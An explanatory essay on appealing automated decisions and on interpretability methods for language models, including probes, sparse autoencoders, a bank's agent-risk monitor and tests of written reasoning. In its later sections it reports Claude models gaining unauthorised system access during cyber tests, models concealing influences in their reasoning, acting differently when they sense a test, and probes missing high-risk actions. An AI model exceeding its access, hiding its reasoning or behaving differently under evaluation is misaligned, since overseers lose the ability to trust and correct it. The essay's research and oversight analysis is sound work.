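Published statistics rarely separate automated decisions from human ones, but they show how appeals work in similar settings. The largest set comes from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans within the US programme for older and disabled people. Insurers often require approval before treatment and increasingly use AI to review requests. KFF, a health research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024.

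In Ireland, a public body called Credit Review examines the main banks' refusals of business and farm loans. gov.ie's *Minister Donohoe welcomes Credit Review's Market Commentary Report* reports 1,014 completed reviews since 2010, 597 of them in the borrower's favour. Some of those borrowers got only a promise that the bank would reconsider later. City AM's *Banks deemed open to lending* gives an older figure for a British appeals scheme for small firms.

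| Decisions | Refusals that people appealed | Appeals that succeeded at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Irish business and farm loans, 2010–2024 | No figure | 59% |
| UK small-business loans | 2% | 40% |

People who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so most unchallenged denials may have been correct. But Medicare Advantage patients left about 3.6 million denials unchallenged in 2024. If only one in ten of those was wrong, patients accepted about as many mistakes as appeals corrected.

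A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong on the information available. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents, in which case the appeal succeeded by adding the missing information. Irish banks often give generic reasons for refusing a loan, yet most completed reviews still favour the borrower, so an appeal can succeed even when the explanation is poor.

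Whether an appeal succeeds may also depend on who hears it. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any denial that the insurer upholds. A government watchdog has suggested that this review makes insurers check their own denials more carefully, although the three markets also differ in other ways.

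There is less evidence on how often people ask for explanations. Stewart estimates that Europeans make two to five requests for their personal data per thousand people each year, but cites no source, and many of these requests have nothing to do with automated decisions. People who do ask may not get a proper answer. Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI (2025), fined a financial company €492,000 after its system refused credit cards to customers with good credit and the company didn't properly answer their requests for reasons. Enforcement Tracker lists a similar fine of €300,000 by Berlin's authority against Deutsche Kreditbank in 2023, but such fines don't reverse the refusal.

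### What each challenge requires

Our applicant's need for a technical explanation depends on what she thinks went wrong.

| Her aim | What she needs most | Technical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Get a better decision next time | Advice that the bank has tested on the model | Necessary |
| Show that the model used an unlawful factor | The result of changing that factor | Necessary, though a public body can obtain it for her |
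| Correct wrong data | Her record and a new run of the model | Unnecessary |
| Add a neglected fact | A reviewer who can consider it | Useful for finding out which facts matter |
| Show that the result was a matter of luck | Results from the bank's other equally good models | Unnecessary |

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to all three kinds of evidence. Their argument is most convincing for wrong data and neglected facts, because the regulation lets people see their data and, after a solely automated decision, give their view to a human. It is least convincing for conflicting models, because it relies partly on a non-binding recital about minimising errors, and a bank might have to build dozens of models to comply.

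Explanations help people contest decisions, as the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but a right to contest also needs a reviewer who can act on what the applicant finds. Ireland's Credit Review can't order a bank to lend, but the bank must follow its recommendation or explain why not. The Irish Farmers Journal reports that banks offered a loan in over 80% of the farm cases where Credit Review recommended one. A duty to answer an independent reviewer can therefore be effective, at least where a few large banks deal with the same reviewer year after year. But a welfare claimant who can't pay her rent shouldn't have to depend on an agency's goodwill, so her reviewer should be able to restore her payments.

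## Whether large language models can be explained well enough

Nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree, and a benefit claimant would learn very little from SHAP values for every word of her letter. If banks and public bodies want to use these models for decisions they must explain, they need other methods of explaining them.

According to *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, experts often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, and makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other areas "where lives are at stake". The plan recommends research on the problem, led by the defence research agency DARPA, but doesn't propose a duty to explain. The 2026 US guidance on banks' model risk leaves out generative AI, so it doesn't set an expectation for explaining language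 models either.

Researchers are trying to explain language models by studying their internal activity and by reading the reasoning that many models write before answering.

### Finding concepts in a model's activity

As a language model reads a loan application, it computes numbers called activations. Trying to work out what each one stands for usually fails because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons.

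A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns a list of activations h into a much longer list of features z, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

z = φ(Wh + b)

ĥ = Vz + c

Training sets the values of W, V, b and c, and φ is a function that removes weak or negative values. In the basic version, training minimises

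‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the features in z)

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activations. The second penalises using many features at once, much as Rudin's search for short rule lists penalises every extra rule. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. If a feature responds to passages about late bills, they might call it "missed payments". The label summarises only some examples, so it can be wrong.

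A probe is simpler, and answers one question about the model's state. For a yes-or-no question, it calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

where w is a list of weights, b is now a single number, and the probe can read the original activations h instead of the features z. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents our loan applicant as born abroad. They record the model's activations on the files of people whose birthplace they know, and choose weights that bring p close to 1 for people born abroad and close to 0 for everyone else. If the probe also works on new files, the information is present in the model.

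But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. A loan officer may remember where an applicant was born and still ignore it. To find out whether birthplace affects the model's decisions, researchers have to change the relevant activations and see whether the decisions change.

### How Claude got from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, used this kind of test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The researchers investigated this in four steps:

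1. They built a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the original's neurons. They kept the original's attention patterns, which move information between words, and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce.
2. They calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer. This gave them an attribution graph, a diagram in which the features are points and the influences are arrows.
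3. They removed the weakest parts and grouped similar features by hand. One path in the simplified graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from there, together with "capital", to "say Austin". A shortcut that skipped Texas existed alongside it.
4. They tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the "say a capital" features barely changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

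The last step, swapping Texas for California, makes this a much better explanation than a list of SHAP values. If the model had only memorised the sentence, the swap would probably not have produced the capital of California.

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from these. This was their own judgement, not a measure of accuracy. Even a good graph showed only a small part of what the model was doing. Anthropic reported at the time that people needed a few hours to understand the results, even for short prompts.

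If a bank used a language model to refuse 400 applicants a week and wanted to trace every refusal this way, at three hours each, the work would take 1,200 hours a week, or about 30 full-time analysts. At the same success rate of about one in four, the analysts would have a satisfying explanation for about 100 of the applicants. They would probably do worse, because a loan file is much longer than a sentence about Dallas.

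### A bank's monitor for AI agents

Two analysts at Barclays have tried the less ambitious task of monitoring AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to look up a share price or place a trade. A bank's logs show what an agent did only after it has acted. The monitor described in *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) reads the agent's activations just before each action. One probe estimates whether the agent needs a tool at that point, and another estimates whether the next action carries low, medium or high risk. Looking something up counts as low risk, while logging in to an account or sending a message outside the firm counts as high risk.

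They trained the probes on a public dataset of agents' actions and tested them on two models that anyone can download. For comparison, the table also includes a score derived from their results for a monitor that rated every action as low-risk.

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about whether a tool was needed | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Correct about the level of risk | 90.3% | 88.5% |
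| Score for always answering "low risk" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk actions that the probe rated high | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |

The tool-use probe is the more useful of the two. In one test, GPT-OSS failed to use a tool in about a third of the cases that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. The risk probe's 90.3% is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the actions were low-risk.

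High-risk actions may be even rarer in a bank. For GPT-OSS, the probe caught 71% of high-risk actions and wrongly gave a high rating to 2.2% of other actions. If one action in 1,000 were high-risk, the probe would catch 71 of the 100 high-risk actions in every 100,000 and raise about 2,200 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

On the original dataset, probes that read the raw activations were more accurate than those that read features. Tatsat and Shater still prefer features because an auditor can see which ones triggered a warning, so the monitor, too, involves a trade-off between accuracy and readability. But the auditor may not learn much from seeing them. The five main risk features they list for GPT-OSS include "password generation / programming", which makes sense, but also "motivation / overcoming challenges", which has no obvious connection to risk.

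They also switched off the most important features to see whether the probe's answer changed. Removing ten features reversed 4 of 10 answers about tool use with GPT-OSS, while removing 200 reversed only one with Gemma. They acknowledge that this test shows what the monitor relies on, not what makes the agent act.

In *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, Mannix (2026) calls the system a research setup, so the system is evidence that a regulated firm takes these methods seriously, but not that one depends on them.

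### What internal evidence adds to release decisions

Companies usually publish a system card with each major model, reporting how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic's cards now include evidence from inside the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, which summarizes the methods the company used on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

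The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, gives a more systematic result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge then scored how clearly the internal evidence linked various states to something the model did. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge's score linked a real choice to the model treating the situation as a test, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Developers have also used such methods to find considerations that a model registered but didn't write down, including in about 24% of training episodes in some coding environments (Digital Applied, 2026).

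Ordinary testing would have missed this useful evidence, because testers who see only the text can't count what a model leaves out. But cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved otherwise. Readers know they should trust the audit less, but they can't tell how much less.

Internal evidence is also only a small part of the case for release. Anthropic's alignment assessments, which check for harmful tendencies, combine this evidence with ordinary tests of behaviour. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive flaw that nobody has noticed. One of the four claims supporting this argument relies on the alignment assessment. The others rely on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and how the company trained these models.

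Events that summer showed what this evidence could miss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a fourth case from its own testing. In all four, the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both flaws in earlier system cards but hadn't anticipated what they would lead to.

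In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents as the reason. The models' behaviour led the company to revise its estimate, which inspecting their internals had not done.

Internal evidence seems more valuable for finding out afterwards what happened. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of such incidents often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted. Using internal evidence this way resembles debugging with SHAP and LIME.

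Outsiders can't easily tell how much internal evidence affects the decision to release a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", although the decisions are usually good. A regulator would want to know in advance what kind of internal finding would stop a release.

### Reasons the model writes for itself

Reading a model's written reasoning takes much less work than studying its activations, and anyone can do it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and co-authors at Anthropic tested how often this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a particular answer. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. Others involved something improper, such as an answer the model seemed to have obtained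 without permission.

The researchers looked at cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. The hint had probably caused the switch, so an honest account of the reasoning should have mentioned it. Usually it didn't:

| Share of reasoning that mentioned the hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All hints | 25% | 39% |
| Improper hints | 20% | 29% |

Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Training a Claude model to solve difficult problems made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

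If a leaked answer can change a model's choice without appearing in its reasoning, so can our applicant's place of birth. In an earlier study by Turpin and co-authors, models often gave answers based on stereotypes and then justified them without mentioning the stereotype, according to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026).

The hint test may underestimate how much a model's written reasoning reveals on harder tasks. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything down, but it may not be able to do a long calculation that way. Later in 2025, METR used more complicated hints that the models had to work through in writing, and the models' reasoning almost always revealed the hint. That December, OpenAI researchers found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning caught far more misbehaviour than those that saw only its actions and answers. So written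 reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to do the task. Checking a company's accounts might require it, but deciding on a short loan application probably doesn't.

Models need written reasoning for fewer tasks than they used to. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A rule that relied on written reasoning could therefore become less effective with each new model, even if nobody tried to evade it.

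Veldanda told five language models that someone else had already made a decision, such as refusing a loan, and asked them only to explain it. Veldanda also asked them to explain the opposite decision in the same case. Apart from four technical failures, the models explained both decisions in every case. A bank that used a language model to write refusal letters could therefore get a fluent justification for whatever its scoring model had decided, and the fluency would be no evidence that the justification was true.

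Veldanda's main finding is that explanations also vary with the person's name or other details of identity. Across 400 pairs of otherwise identical cases, the explanations differed in length by 30 words on average. But this average counts differences in either direction, and almost any change to a prompt changes the wording of the answer. Two names from the same ethnic group might have produced a similar gap. The result matters for fairness because it shows that models explain otherwise identical cases differently, but it doesn't by itself show that one group gets worse explanations.

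### How far the research can go

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for optimism in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that people can't rule out dangerous behaviour in a system they don't understand, and that opacity already keeps AI out of some valuable roles, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires explanations. He hoped that researchers would be able to examine a model much as doctors examine a brain with MRI, probably within five to ten years. Because AI was advancing so fast, Anthropic set a nearer goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

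Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Large language models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions together produce the behaviour.
2. Scientists seldom understand such systems by tracing their smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't follow individual molecules of air.
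3. A description short enough for people to grasp would have to leave out most of the model, including the unusual cases where failures are most likely.
4. So researchers should study patterns across the whole network and not expect to find a readable mechanism.

The third premise matters most for policy. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a leading model takes up terabytes, whereas a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. This argument is convincing about the whole model, which a bank's supervisor wants to understand, but less convincing about the single decision our applicant wants to understand. The path from Dallas to Austin fits in a sentence because it concerns only one answer.

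They also point to the field's record. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts explained the model's behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly. In a 2021 study of a smaller model, a neuron seemed to have a clear meaning until the researchers tried a different set of sentences. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. The simpler probes were more accurate in the Barclays results too.

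Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". That was already too harsh in May 2025, because Lindsey and colleagues had changed Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento, as their explanation predicted. But the leading laboratories have since moved some way towards Hendrycks and Hiscott's view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure whether its methods helped. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, discusses one inspiration, an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed the signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were active when it recognised a test, and then tested it again.

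A year later, Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by taking them apart. It had since shifted its priorities towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

Nanda's position lies between Amodei's and that of Hendrycks and Hiscott. He argued in May 2025 that interpretability would probably never be reliable enough on its own to guarantee the safety of systems far more capable than people. The tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of a model's workings to check the results against. It is also hard to prove that something is absent. If researchers find no evidence that a model uses an applicant's birthplace, they may have looked in the wrong place.

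Nanda still thinks the research is worthwhile because it adds a layer of protection that fails in different ways from ordinary testing. A probe that needs little computing power could check everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate monitor. How much protection this adds depends on how the checks are arranged. With the Barclays figures, the second monitor would have to examine only about 2,250 of 100,000 actions, which saves a lot of money. But it would never check the 29 high-risk actions the probe missed. To catch those, the bank would need a check that didn't depend on the probe.

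Nanda's view fits the evidence best. Probes already work well enough on some narrow questions to be worth using alongside other checks. Anthropic could meet its 2027 goal without satisfying the law on lending, because detecting most problems with a model is different from giving every refused applicant the true reasons. The recent results give no basis for predicting when it will be possible to give applicants those reasons.

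### What a regulator would need before relying on these methods

A regulator needs to know how often a method misses problems and how often it raises false alarms. The best way to find out is to plant known faults in a model and see whether people who don't know about them can find them. If they find all 300 planted faults, the rule of three puts the true miss rate below about 1%, as long as real faults are no harder to find than planted ones. That is a big assumption, because engineers can only plant faults they have thought of. The regulator would also need separate figures for each use, since a method that detects stolen passwords may be useless for detecting discrimination.

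Coverage matters as well as accuracy. A method that explains a quarter of decisions very well may be useful to a researcher who can choose which examples to study, but a welfare office can't choose which claimants are owed reasons. The decisions the method can't explain are also unlikely to be a random sample, and may well include the unusual cases that most need checking. A regulator could require the office to count the cases the method can't explain and have an official decide them without the model.

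Outside researchers should be able to repeat the results. Anthropic has released its tools for tracing models, which anyone can use on models whose parameters are public. Researchers can therefore check the method, but not what the company reports about Claude. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 before its release with ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit METR's summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's own report to work from in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future because the company has since announced that independent evaluators will get more information.

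A 2025 experiment suggests that finding a model's flaws depends heavily on access to its internals and training data. Samuel Marks and co-authors at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send it prompts and read its answers, failed. Four teams is a tiny sample, and access to the training data may explain much of the difference, but most banks that buy a language model have only the kind of access the fourth team had.

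A bank that wants a supervisor to accept internal evidence will therefore need a supplier that lets examiners record and change the activations of the exact version the bank uses, and that keeps this version available for as long as customers can complain. The supplier would also have to repeat the tests after every update. Tatsat and Shater warn that features may shift between versions of a model, so a probe that reliably recognised birthplace in one version could be detecting something else in the next.
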